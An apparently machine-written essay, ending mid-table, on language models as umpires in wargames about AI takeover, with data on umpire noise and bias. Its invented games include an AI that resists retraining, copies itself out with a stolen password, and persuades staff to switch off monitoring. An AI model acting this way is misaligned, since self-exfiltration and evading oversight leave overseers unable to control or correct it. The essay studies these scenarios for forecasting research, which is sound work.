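# Language models as umpires of simulated AI takeovers: how one umpire narrows the range of futures

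## Simulated AI takeovers and the umpire's part in them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over what determines the world's future, such as governments, armies, money and computing power, and people cannot take that control back. An AI takeover scenario is a step-by-step account of how this might happen, or nearly happen, from some starting point. Because there is no past takeover to study, researchers can only reason about how one might unfold, write scenarios, or play one through as a group.

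Playing through a simulated AI takeover means running a wargame. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) defines a wargame as a "reality-based decision-making game for one or more human ...". The game doesn't have to involve a war, and people have wargamed disaster response, technical failures and political crises. Strictly speaking, a game with no human players is only a simulated wargame, though Hogan and Brennen don't insist on the distinction.

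Some wargames give players a menu of moves and a rulebook that fixes what each move does. Games about AI takeover are usually much more open-ended, because nobody can list in advance everything a government or a very capable AI might try. *Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, describes open-ended games as ones in which players state their moves in ordinary language and "adjudicators propose outcomes". The adjudicator is the umpire, also called the game master, facilitator, judge or control. An umpire may use dice and tables or personal judgement, and either way the players must treat the ruling as fact for the rest of the game.

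### One turn of an invented game

Suppose four people play a game set in the spring of 2029. One plays an American AI company, one the US government, one the Chinese government, and one the company's newest AI system, which secretly wants to avoid retraining. Each writes down a move without seeing the others' moves. The company decides to test the system for two months before selling it. The US government demands a report on how much computing power the company uses. The Chinese government tries to steal the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run a copy. The AI uses a contractor's password to try to copy itself to rented servers.

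The umpire reads the four moves together and decides how each one turns out. The tests turn up nothing alarming. The company files its report a little late. The theft fails, and the company finds out about it. The copying works but leaves a trace in a log that nobody has read yet. The umpire then narrates the result and adds that a junior security engineer has noticed an odd bill from a cloud provider and can't get her manager to listen.

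No player asked for the engineer, but she is now part of the world that the players respond to in the next round. The government might offer her protection, and the AI might try to discredit her.

A single different ruling can change the rest of the game, even with the same players and opening moves. If the umpire rules instead that the copying fails and sets off an alarm, the company cuts the system's network access, the White House calls a meeting, and the AI player spends the rest of the game bargaining from a sealed server. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely it is that an AI could use a stolen password without anyone noticing, but the umpire has to pick an answer, and every later ruling builds on it.

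### Games with human umpires

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, began in 2017 as a free-form exercise. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. In the free-form version, players picked their own roles and tried whatever they liked. The facilitator decided the results, sometimes with the help of a random number generator, and announced a "world update" at the start of the next turn. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". One three-player game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a Chinese city on Mars about to receive its first 10,000 citizens, and a human-level AI, with insiders' ratings of its safety ranging from 25% to 75%. Much of that scenario came from one person, because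 the facilitator had determined both the technological progress and the effects of the players' actions.

The designers then made the game more rigid. They added a technology tree, which sets out which advances must come before others, and used dice to decide whether research succeeded. They did this partly because the free-form games had varied so much that Avin and colleagues found it hard to see patterns in them.

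In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) review 43 games of the more structured version, almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, two states and two technology companies, committed to their moves without seeing each other's, and the facilitator resolved all the moves at once. Each team had a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power, which informed the rulings. The game still needed "significant on-the-spot judgement", and facilitators differed somewhat in how they ruled on, for example, the nationalisation of a company or the safety of an advanced AI system. The ruling on safety may well decide how a takeover game ends.

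Three people facilitated all 43 games. They had also designed the game, and they recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks and shared lessons between sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list this as a limitation and acknowledge that the facilitators pushed narratives "in particular directions", both openly and unintentionally. The worry that one umpire's habits shape every future therefore predates language models.

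The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario AI 2027, runs a tabletop exercise that comes closer to simulating an actual AI takeover. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run more than 30 iterations, each taking about four hours with 8 to 14 people. The game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen its weights. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance describes a version that opens in January 2028 and calls the umpire "Reality". Reality plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months.

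Dice can also settle what the AI wants. Steven Adler, who played the AI in one session, rolled a character that was not evil but would put its own preservation ahead of doing right by humanity.

The AI Futures Project stresses that every session is different. Most end with superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't. Taiwan gets invaded in some games, and a few escalate to a world war. Cyberattacks happen in every game, but a list of endings isn't enough to tell why. They may be close to inevitable in such a race, the starting position, which includes stolen weights, may encourage them, or players may choose them because facilitators tend to let them work.

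A participant in two sessions described how much the outcome depended on the set-up. The humans won easily by negotiating a pause when the US government was unusually competent and worried, but the AIs won easily when China had that role instead. The same participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercise. The umpire at least partly decides how well persuasion works in a game, so this is a doubt about the rulings as much as about AI.

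Another player, who had tried both this exercise and a shorter one for about forty people, wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies. In both games, it seemed limited by the game master's time, which allowed only quick ad hoc calls. A dozen inventive people can produce more plans in half an hour than one umpire can think through.

### Why designers turned to models

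A language model is cheap, doesn't tire, and can read every player's plan in seconds. By Gruetzemacher and colleagues' account, full-scale wargames take months to a year or more to plan, and they need a large staff on the day. Tabletop exercises take less work, but *Rehearsing the future* still considers them practical mostly for elite groups such as officers and senior managers. It presents an alternative, a single-player game about misinformation in an election, in which an AI game master writes the story, controls the other characters and shapes the consequences of the player's choices. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project sought a developer for an online version of its wargame that might eventually reach millions of players, with language models controlling the other characters so that its staff need not facilitate.

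Some groups already use AI to adjudicate games. The rules for a Contrary Research retreat describe an AI race game for five teams that covers mid-2026 to mid-2028 in six rounds. Each team secretly submits one to three actions, and an AI game master processes them together, updates the world and narrates the results. At the US Army War College, a few seminars used language models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year, according to War Room (2026).

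Automated games are also attractive because they can be repeated all night, while a human group might play a scenario only once or twice. Hogan and Brennen saw this repetition as a way of "elucidating a full spectrum of possible outcomes". Whether it does that depends on where the variation between runs comes from.

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and adds a token drawn at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws lower-scoring tokens. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. Suppose an umpire's next word must be "succeeds" or "fails", and the model scores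 "succeeds" one point higher. The move then succeeds 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Temperature changes the gap between the two probabilities, but "succeeds" remains the more likely word. The scores come from training. A model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers and on judgements, often made by people, of which answers are better. This turns a text predictor into an assistant.

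### Snow Globe and the model jury

Hogan and Brennen's system, Snow Globe, was an early attempt to automate open-ended wargames from start to finish. They released it in 2024 through the laboratory arm of In-Q-Tel (IQT), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Models can play the characters, and a model called the control acts as umpire. The control receives the players' plans and a simple main instruction to combine them into "a cohesive narrative" of the next month, or whatever period the game uses. Hogan and Brennen added "Include unexpected consequences" to get events that no player had planned, such as riots or terrorist attacks.

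One demonstration of Snow Globe automated an existing exercise about AI incidents, in which participants draw a random problem involving AI, then a series of complications, and say how they would respond. A small group of people may need twenty minutes or more. Snow Globe, with one model player in place of the group, took less than a minute on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, a single card could run a thousand games in under 17 hours.

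In Hogan and Brennen's second demonstration, the umpire had more to do. The leaders of two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, each stated a plan for the coming year, and the umpire narrated the result. Hogan and Brennen ran three versions 20 times each. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run of 20 when both leaders had instructions to avoid war, in 4 when only Crimsonia's leader was a hawk, and in 14 when both were. They warned against taking the raw probabilities too seriously, but the comparison does show that the players' instructions can affect the ending even when an umpire narrates it. It is much weaker evidence of variety. The software randomised its output so that no two runs were identical, but the 14 wars could have differed in wording and still followed the same course. Repetition from one move to the next was one of the most common faults in the umpire's rulings.

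The CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation later worked with IQT on games that paired people with AI assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these games, which six people played in April 2025. In an earlier trial, the team had tailored an assistant to each participant and was surprised by how similarly the assistants behaved. The survey used to tailor them may have been partly responsible. But the team also noticed that Mistral 7B, the small model it was using, often steered towards diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned character would not have. A larger model, GPT-3.5, did this less. Both models are now very old, and they were playing characters and assistants rather than umpiring, but this is a documented case of a model's own tendencies affecting how it played its assigned roles.

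A 2026 simulation of the AI race leaves fewer decisions to any single model. Four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek), each played by its own model, compete over yearly turns. Each turn, a company chooses up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power or lobbying a government. Ordinary code handles most of the accounting, and juries of Claude, GPT and Gemini make the remaining decisions. One jury checks proposed moves before they take effect. Another scores the state of the world and each company's conduct. At the end of each year, a third updates the character of the United States and China, including their openness and appetite for risk. It takes the median of the three models' verdicts and moves each value by at most five points on a 100-point scale.

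The developers ran dozens of three-year games. The companies could always message each other, and runs in which they did received higher scores for global prosperity. That may mean that communication made the simulated world better off, or only that the jurors, who award the score, approve of communication. Claude, GPT and Gemini served as both players and jurors. The choice of juror also made a visible difference, because earlier models struggled with the arithmetic needed to enforce the rules and newer ones did not. The developers presented the work as a proof of concept and made no claims about where longer games would settle.

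Most model-umpired games have no jury, and in a fully automated game a single model may write both the moves and the rulings. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, considers this dangerous because the model's language then "determines both what an actor attempts and what becomes simulated reality". Matlin includes a failure of strategic imagination in a list of possible failures.

A rough calculation shows how much an umpire with favourite answers could narrow the range of futures. Consider a game of eight turns with four rulings a turn, where each ruling can go one of two ways. That makes 32 rulings and about 4.3 billion possible histories. An umpire that was evenly split on every ruling would almost certainly produce a thousand different histories in a thousand runs. If the umpire instead gives its favourite answer to each ruling 95% of the time, the players' moves stay fixed and the rulings are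 independent, about 190 of the thousand runs will follow exactly the same history, and roughly another 330 will depart from it in a single ruling. Real games are messier, since players react to what happens, and some rulings ought to come out the same way nearly every time. But sampling would give each run its own wording, so readers might not notice the overlap and might overestimate how many different futures they have seen.

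## Free, semi-rigid and rigid umpiring

Wargame designers have disagreed for about two centuries over how much freedom to give the umpire. In the 1820s Georg von Reisswitz, a Prussian officer, developed Kriegsspiel (German for "war game"), in which two sides moved troops across a map and an umpire used tables and dice to work out the results of combat. If cannon fired on a line of infantry, the umpire rolled a die, looked up the result and removed the losses. The umpire didn't have to judge how effective the cannon were, because Reisswitz had already set that in the tables.

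War games became a routine part of Prussian military education, and other major powers came to believe that the games had helped Prussia win its wars of 1866 and 1870. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, notes that umpiring by judgement became more popular as the games spread. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, attributes the change to the rules being too slow for real operations. In the "free Kriegsspiel" of the years after 1870, as defined by the Naval Postgraduate School, both sides gave their plans to an umpire, who used historical precedent, experience and reasoned debate to decide which would prevail. Tables could still govern how far troops could march, but there were no rules for resolving battles.

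Free umpiring let players try things that no table covered, such as a bribe or a feint. But players could no longer check a ruling against the printed rules, and two umpires could rule differently on the same move without either breaking a rule.

The U.S. Naval War College's 2013 *War Gamers' Handbook* still classifies umpiring by how much freedom the umpire has. In rigid umpiring, results follow "predetermined rules, data, and procedures". In free umpiring, they follow the umpire's professional judgement and experience. In semi-rigid umpiring, the umpire works out a result by the rigid method and may then modify or overrule it. The handbook compares rigid umpiring to chess and free umpiring to judging an art show. Rigid umpiring leaves less room for the umpire's bias but may work poorly for moves that nobody foresaw. The college's war gaming department often uses free umpiring, because its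 games about operations and strategy depend on expert judgement.

The handbook also distinguishes closed umpiring, in which the umpires decide the results without the players, from open umpiring, in which the two sides meet and decide the results in something like a guided discussion.

By these definitions, most of the AI games described so far are free or close to it. Snow Globe's umpire had no rules about what should work. The designers of Intelligence Rising moved from free towards semi-rigid umpiring when they added a technology tree and dice for research. The four-company race simulation is also nearer to semi-rigid, because code does most of the accounting. The AI Futures Project's exercise uses dice, but dice alone don't make a game rigid. If the umpire gives a cyberattack a 70% chance of success and then rolls, the umpire still used judgement to choose the 70%.

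### The umpire as the dominant player

The handbook's glossary describes the umpire as an "impartial judge". Two years before the handbook came out, Downes-Martin (2011), a professor at the same college, had attacked that idea in a conference talk titled *Adjudication*. He called the umpire the *diabolus in machina* (the devil in the machine) in the talk's subtitle.

His argument begins with tactical battles, where an umpire can plausibly be impartial. The umpire can use physics and long experience of small-unit combat to work out what could happen when two forces meet, and somebody could check that range of results. A shell can fly only so far, for example, and a supply column can cover only so many miles a day. The umpire then rolls dice to choose a result, or picks the one that will confront the players with the problem the game's sponsor wants to study.

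For a new kind of strategic problem, nobody knows the range of possible results. Downes-Martin gives the example of an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, which he says has never happened. The umpire therefore has to decide which results are possible, as well as which one happens and who finds out about it. Deciding what is possible means deciding how the world works, so umpires in effect write the rules during play. They do so "from a position of ignorance", because they know no more about the situation than the players do.

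Game organisers commonly give the umpires expert advisers. Downes-Martin objects that if the advisers understand the situation better than the players, it's hard to see why the sponsor didn't have the advisers play. If they don't, he argues, they are guessing like everyone else, but their guesses bind the players. He also cites psychological research on overconfidence, and argues that the senior people who tend to become umpires are especially likely to mistake past success for skill in a new situation. His case doesn't depend on this research, because even a modest umpire would have to decide whether the cyberattack works.

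In a journal article also called *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) put the mistake more sharply, writing that designers treat umpires as "impartial controllers instead of dominant players". He proposes treating them as players, and recording and analysing their decisions along with everyone else's. He also wants analysts to study players' beliefs and reasons more than their moves, because he thinks people predict their own decisions badly but hold on to their beliefs. A 2009 nuclear wargame at the college took this second approach. Players recorded the message they meant each move to send, and analysts compared it with how the other side interpreted the move. Nobody collected the same records from the umpires, although Downes-Martin thought this would be easy.

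An AI takeover is the kind of problem he had in mind, since it too has never happened. In the invented game set in 2029, the umpire ruled that the AI's copying worked and left a trace in a log that nobody had read. That one ruling determined what a stolen password can achieve, how good the company's monitoring is, and who knows about the breach when the next round begins.

In one respect, a language model umpire is easier to study as a player than a human umpire, because researchers can give it the same moves again in a fresh session with no record of its first ruling.

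### Mouat's independent odds

Another way to reduce the umpire's dominance is to share the judgement. *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020) draws on more than thirty years of running matrix games, which have few preset rules. A player states something that happens and gives reasons why it would work (pros), and the other players can give reasons why it wouldn't (cons). If nobody has a good objection, it happens. Otherwise the group needs a way to decide whether it does.

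An umpire can decide alone, but Mouat warns that players may then feel the game is scripted. The group can talk until it agrees, which may take a long time. Experts can rule on technical questions, such as whether a certain kind of hack is possible. In hobby games, players often roll two six-sided dice and need a total of 7 or more. They add a point for each strong argument in favor of the move and subtract one for each strong argument against it. A move with evenly balanced arguments therefore succeeds 58.3% of the time. Mouat calls this tilt toward success a "narrative bias" and likes it because it helps the story along.

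For policy and analytical games, Mouat recommends a method called estimative probability. After the arguments, everyone present chooses a card with a percentage on it, without discussion, and they all reveal their cards at once. The facilitator combines the cards into a single chance of success and rolls dice against it. In the 2020 guide, he suggests using either the most common card or the median. Epstein reports that in the 2023 version Mouat uses the median for groups of fewer than about twenty and also records the spread of the cards.

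Suppose seven people judge whether an AI can talk an engineer into switching off a monitoring system, and their cards read 10, 50, 70, 70, 70, 90 and 90. The median is 70%, while the mean would be 64% because the one sceptic pulls it down. Using the median limits the effect of one extreme guess, and choosing cards without discussion keeps a senior or confident person from setting everyone else's number. Recording the spread shows that someone thought the plan was nearly hopeless, and an analyst may learn more from that disagreement than from the dice roll. Numbered cards also avoid the ambiguity of words. Mouat (2025), in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, points out that no adjective means a 30% chance to most people.

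The method depends on who the players are. Mouat bases it on research into the wisdom of crowds, which works best when people know different things and judge independently. He also warns that competitive players may vote for their own side. Even honest, independent votes would add little if the players had all learned about AI from the same few essays.

### What stays the same from run to run

If researchers play the same scenario a hundred times with one free umpire, that umpire's beliefs and habits affect every run. Suppose the umpire thinks an AI with a stolen password would succeed in copying itself 70% of the time. If the umpire rolls dice using that probability, the AI succeeds in about 70 of the 100 runs. If the umpire instead narrates whatever seems most likely, the AI succeeds in all 100, and the researchers never see a future in which it fails.

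Human umpires are seldom that consistent. Dstl's *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), a set of slides from the UK defence ministry's science and technology laboratory, warns that rulings on similar actions in matrix games can vary significantly between games, and even within one game, and that they may reflect the umpires' own knowledge and world-view. A free umpire can therefore be both erratic and biased, and the erratic rulings may make the bias harder to see.

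Rigid umpiring removes most of the erratic variation in umpiring. Dstl describes its game Contested as essentially a matrix game with rigid umpiring. Players have an extensive list of actions to guide them, and a booklet gives each action's chances of success and possible effects, so the odds are the same whoever runs the game. Those odds are still somebody's opinion, even after peer review, expert advice and playtesting. The designers say they meant the outcomes to steer play towards certain types of situation and away from others. Playing Contested a hundred times would change the dice rolls but keep the same assumptions about how the world works.

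The assumptions are at least written down. A reader who thinks an action should succeed 20% of the time instead of 50% can change the number and play again, but an umpire's world-view is much harder to change.

Under semi-rigid umpiring, both the rulebook author's numbers and the umpire's habits in adjusting them carry over from game to game. The more often the umpire departs from the rules, the more those habits affect the results. When a group pools its odds, the beliefs its members all share carry over, and Dstl warns that pooling can reinforce group-think. Dice can add variety under any of these methods, but only within odds that somebody has set.

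### The same 378 moves under four methods

Epstein measured how much the umpiring method matters when the umpire is a language model, using nine games about a real AI security incident. In July 2026, AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The game is about the aftermath, especially what investigators could prove. Its seven roles include the lab and its rivals, a regulator, investigators, sceptics, and the AI agents that come next. This isn't a takeover game, but a takeover game could easily raise some of the same questions, such as whether outsiders get to see the evidence and whether new agents continue the old ones' work.

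Each of the nine games lasts six one-month turns. Fixed scripts supply all the moves, 42 per game and 378 in total, so no player reacts to a ruling. Each move comes with the player's stated chance of success and a list of pros and cons. The games combine three standards of evidence with three sets of dice rolls. Under one standard, the actors accept only behaviour as proof of what the agents intended, and under another they also accept the agents' written reasoning.

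The umpire turns this information into two numbers, a difficulty and a modifier. The modifier is added to the roll of a 20-sided die, and the move succeeds if the total reaches the difficulty. Epstein kept the same moves and rolls but changed the umpire. The only other difference was that each model's input included its own earlier rulings in the game.

Under rigid umpiring, a formula sets the difficulty. If the player states a chance of p per cent,

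difficulty = round((100 − p) / 5) + 1,

with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 20. The modifier is the number of pros minus the number of cons, with a limit of 3 in either direction, plus any adjustment for the player's resources. A stated chance of 60% gives 40/5 + 1 = 9. Twelve of the die's twenty faces show 9 or more, so before the modifier the formula simply gives players the odds they asked for. Epstein acknowledges that this stretches the word "rigid", because the Naval War College has in mind tables built from data that the players can't influence.

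In his worked example, a player states a 60% chance, the modifier is +2 and the die shows 10. The total of 12 beats the difficulty of 9, so the move succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same move, set a difficulty of 12 with no modifier, so the same roll of 10 failed.

The rulebook gave this move a 70% chance of success, since any roll of 7 or more would do, and Gemini gave it 45%. The outcomes differ only when the die shows a number from 7 to 11, which happens a quarter of the time. Two umpires who are 25 points apart on a move's chances will therefore still agree three times out of four on whether it worked. Epstein counts only changed outcomes, and so misses disagreements that don't change the result of a particular roll.

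Under semi-rigid umpiring, a model started from the rulebook's numbers, weighed the quality of the arguments, and could adjust the result within limits if it gave written reasons. Under free umpiring, the model used its own judgment to set the difficulty and treated the player's stated odds as one more claim. Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 each umpired all 378 moves under both methods.

The fourth method adapts Mouat's estimative probability. Opus, Gemini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6 served separately as free umpires. Each estimated the chance of success, and the panel's ruling was the median of the four estimates. Members could also answer "not sure", an option Epstein borrowed from Mouat's methods for voting without dice.

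Epstein at first took the median difficulty and the median modifier separately, but a move's chance of success depends on both together. On one move, the four models set difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12, with modifiers of 3, 3, 9 and 6. The resulting chances of success were 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%, so the models that chose difficulties of 11 and 17 gave the move the same chance. When Epstein switched to the median chance of success, the ruling changed on 307 of the 378 moves.

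### How often a model disagreed with itself

About six weeks later, Epstein had Opus and Gemini rule on the moves again, with the same dice rolls. The share of outcomes that changed is the model's noise floor. It was 2.9% for Opus and 6.1% for Gemini under semi-rigid umpiring, and 15.9% for Opus and 13.5% for Gemini under free umpiring. In a game of 42 moves, a second pass by Opus would reverse about one outcome under semi-rigid umpiring and six or seven under free umpiring.

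Before seeing any data, Epstein expected an umpire that starts from a given number to vary less than one that starts from nothing, but he didn't know how large the gap would be. It was 13 points for Opus (95% interval 9.5 to 16.4) and 7.4 points for Gemini (3.4 to 11.6). Neither model was steadier under free umpiring in any of the nine games. Both methods gave the models the same information, so the extra variation must come from letting them set the difficulty themselves.

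Copying the rulebook doesn't fully explain why semi-rigid umpiring was steady. Gemini and Opus had the same instruction to start from the rules and adjust where the argument warranted it. Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty in 92.9% of its semi-rigid rulings and Opus in only 16.4%, yet Opus was more consistent.

Replacing Opus with Gemini changed 7.7% of outcomes under semi-rigid umpiring and 17.5% under free umpiring. Some of this is noise, because each model also changes some outcomes when asked again. The two models' average noise was 4.4% for semi-rigid umpiring and 14.7% for free, so under free umpiring, asking the same model again changed nearly as many outcomes as asking another company's model. Two models with no real differences would still disagree at about these average rates. Subtracting them leaves 3.3 and 2.8 points for the change of model, and Epstein cautions that nine games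 are too few to confirm even these differences.

He also compared Opus called directly with Opus running inside an agent program, which adds its own instructions and tool access. The two versions disagreed on 5.0% of outcomes under semi-rigid umpiring and 14.6% under free umpiring, and he couldn't distinguish either figure from noise. The Opus rows in the table are for the agent version.

| Umpire | Outcomes changed on a second run | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's | Net change in successes | Correlation of stated odds with difficulty |
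|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-rigid, Opus 5 | 2.9% | 19 of 378 | −13 | −0.65 |
| Semi-rigid, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 18 of 378 | +8 | −0.93 |
| Free, Opus 5 | 15.9% | 47 of 378 | +9 | −0.41 |
| Free, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.5% | 44 of 378 | −20 | −0.31 |
| Panel of four | No second run | 40 of 378 | +8 | +0.09 |

The last column of the table shows how closely the difficulty each umpire set tracked the players' stated odds of success. A correlation of −1 means that difficulty falls exactly in step as the stated odds rise, as the rulebook requires, and 0 means that the stated odds don't predict difficulty at all. Gemini followed the stated odds closely under semi-rigid umpiring and much less closely when it ruled freely. The panel hardly followed them at all. A rulebook that accepts stated odds rewards players who exaggerate, but an umpire that ignores them may discard the judgement of the person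 who has thought hardest about the plan.

Under the rulebook, 271 of the 378 moves succeeded. The panel reversed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the total rose by only 8. The average chance of success also differed little between umpires. Checking for bias by comparing overall success rates would therefore show almost nothing, even though the free umpires reversed about one outcome in eight. Epstein estimates that a little over half of those reversals were noise.

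He also broke down the variation in the chances of success that Opus and Gemini gave under the two methods. Differences between the moves accounted for 34% of it, while the method, the model and the interaction between them accounted for less than 7% altogether. The remaining 59% fit no pattern the design could detect, and some of it must be the models' own noise. So someone who knew the model and the method would still struggle to predict the ruling on a given move.

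### A panel that was never unsure

None of the panel's 1,511 rulings was "not sure". Epstein would have counted any stated confidence below 0.4 that way, but the lowest was 0.56 and the average was 0.76. Four human experts, asked hundreds of times about the aftermath of a new kind of AI break-in, would presumably have been unsure sometimes. Mouat reads "not sure" votes as a sign of how much a result matters to people and how far it divides them, and the panel's rulings lacked that information. Epstein doesn't know whether a prompt that forced the models to consider answering "not sure" would bring out real doubt or mere compliance.

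The spread of the panel's odds was no more helpful. Epstein had predicted that the members would disagree most on the moves whose outcomes were most fragile. The panel departed from the rulebook's outcome on 9.1% of moves when its members were close together, 10.9% when they were moderately far apart and 10.5% when they were furthest apart, a correlation of 0.02. This weakens the case for using the spread to flag fragile outcomes. But the test measured fragility by disagreement with the rulebook, and Epstein never ran the panel twice. A wide spread might still predict that the panel would reach a different outcome on a second run.

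No single model dominated the panel. Leaving out one member and taking the median of the other three changed 3.8% of outcomes on average, and it made little difference which member was left out. This test doesn't show how a panel of different models would compare, or how much the same panel's rulings would vary if it ruled again.

### The finding that rested on 15 rulings

The Long Game Project, the consultancy that Epstein founded, had already published four findings from this exercise using the rulebook. Each move had written effects that would follow if it succeeded, so Epstein could apply each umpire's rulings and check which findings still followed. Two depended on whether a running total, to which many moves contributed, crossed a threshold, and the other two depended on whether one particular move succeeded.

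| Finding | Rulings it rests on, across nine games | Games in which it occurred under the rulebook | Range under the model umpires, including second runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition on releasing future agents is adopted | 190 | 9 | 8 to 9 |
| Outside investigators get access to a phase of the incident that the lab had kept in-house | 76 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 |
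| Investigators acknowledge that an AI's written reasoning may not show why it acted | 11 | 8 | 7 to 8 |

The finding about the next generation of agents changed the most, and it is probably the one that a reader worried about AI takeover would care about most. The new agents carried on in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. In the models' first runs, every change was towards more such games, which alone would have suggested that the published result was too low. In the second runs, the count rose from 6 to 7 for Opus under semi-rigid umpiring but fell for the other three combinations of model and umpiring, including from 8 to 6 for Gemini under semi-rigid umpiring. Part of the apparent difference between umpires was therefore variation between runs of the same model.

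Epstein recommends counting the rulings behind a conclusion before judging how good the umpire is. A finding that rests on many rulings can hold even if a few are reversed, unless the reversals mostly push the result in the same direction and it is already close to its threshold. A finding that rests on a single move in each game is easier to overturn. But the number of rulings can't be the whole explanation, because the finding about written reasoning rests on only 11, fewer than any other, and never changed by more than one game. How close the dice rolls were to the required number must matter too. Epstein presents the rule as a hypothesis drawn from four findings.

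The advice is still useful for a takeover game. Even in a game with many moves, the main result, such as whether the AI escapes or whether anyone notices in time, can depend on one or two rulings. If a research team ran such a game ten times with a free umpire and the AI escaped in seven of them, the team might have learned mainly how its umpire judges the deciding move.

These results don't show which umpire was right. The game has no correct answers, and Epstein had no human umpires rule on the same moves for comparison. He plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of them without seeing the models' rulings. Until somebody does this, a low noise floor shows only that a method is consistent, and a rulebook is perfectly consistent even if its odds are poor. The models also knew less than a human umpire would, since they saw the background, the move, the player's resources and their own past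 rulings but not the full state of the game. All the results come from one scenario, and the moves were much the same in all nine games.

Epstein held the moves fixed so he could trace every changed outcome to the umpire. In a live game, where players react to each ruling, small differences between umpires might grow into completely different histories, or the players might reach the same ending through different events.

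He also measured only the umpires' rulings. The umpires gave reasons for their decisions, but he didn't compare the events and characters that a narrating umpire adds to a game. Two runs under the same free umpire could differ in six or seven outcomes and still both include a junior engineer who notices something odd and fails to get her manager to listen.

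## Homogeneity, bias and noise, and what repeated runs can show

Two such runs have different rulings but much the same story. Umpire homogeneity, the narrowing that comes from using one umpire for every run, can affect one of the four relevant levels of a game without affecting another.

The cast is everyone the umpire adds to the game, such as a junior engineer, a manager who won't listen or a senator who calls a hearing. The plot is the chain of events, such as an odd bill, an ignored warning, a breach and an emergency meeting. The rulings are the umpire's decisions about whether the players' moves succeed. The ending is the state of the world when play stops, which researchers usually sort into a few classes such as takeover, negotiated pause or continued human control.

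Endings are the easiest part of a run to count, but they don't show how the run got there. Two runs can both end in takeover even though the AI bribed a ministry in one and copied itself to rented servers in the other, and a government trying to prevent takeovers would want to know which happened. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that good professional games investigate processes more than results, and that the endpoint may mean less than the play before it. Cohen is criticizing the use of models as players, but the argument is also a reason not to judge variety by endings alone.

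An umpire's rulings can be very noisy and still produce the same story nearly every time. Suppose an AI player tries to escape from its company's servers once a turn for eight turns, and the umpire in effect tosses a coin for each attempt. If researchers submit the same attempt twice, the two rulings will disagree half the time, far above the noise floors Epstein measured. Yet the AI escapes in 99.6% of runs, because it stays in only if all eight attempts fail. The escape comes early in some runs and late in others, and readers could easily mistake this variation in timing for a range of futures.

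A rulebook, by contrast, gives the same odds every time, but players who try different things under it can reach very different endings.

### Bias, and futures that really are alike

An umpire is biased if its rulings are wrong on average, for instance if it lets the AI take over in 80% of games when the right figure is 50%. Noise is the variation in an umpire's rulings when it sees the same moves again. Both differ from homogeneity, since a biased umpire may produce very varied runs, some of them impossible, and a homogeneous umpire may be right.

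Runs sometimes have the same outcome for good reason. No company can build a chip factory in a month, so an umpire should rule against the attempt in every run. The cyberattacks in every session of the AI Futures Project's exercise may be another example.

One way to test agreement between runs is to change the facts and see whether the agreement goes away. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames with AI players in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The repetition might have been reasonable if every game had put Napoleon in his historical position. Because the games differed, League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the model was reciting history. They propose starting from the historical record and adding departures until the model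 stops following it.

France was a player in those games, but researchers could test an umpire the same way. If an umpire always lets the AI copy itself to outside servers, they could rewrite the scenario so that the company has cut every outside connection. If the umpire still lets the copying succeed, the agreement between the earlier runs was probably a habit.

### A thousand runs with one umpire

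Suppose a research team wants to know the chance p that a certain starting position leads to a takeover. It plays n independent runs with one umpire and reports the share that end in takeover. If the umpire's long-run share is q, then

expected squared error = (q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n.

In words, the error is the bias squared plus the variance divided by the number of runs. More runs shrink only the variance term.

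Two umpires could judge the same scenario with the same players, with umpire A ending 80% of runs in takeover and umpire B ending 20%. After 1,000 runs, the standard error for either would be √(0.8 × 0.2/1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. Teams using A and B would report 80% and 20% respectively, each give or take 2.5 points, so both results would look precise despite being 60 points apart.

If the right answer happened to be 50%, the errors would be as follows for both umpires.

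| Runs | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
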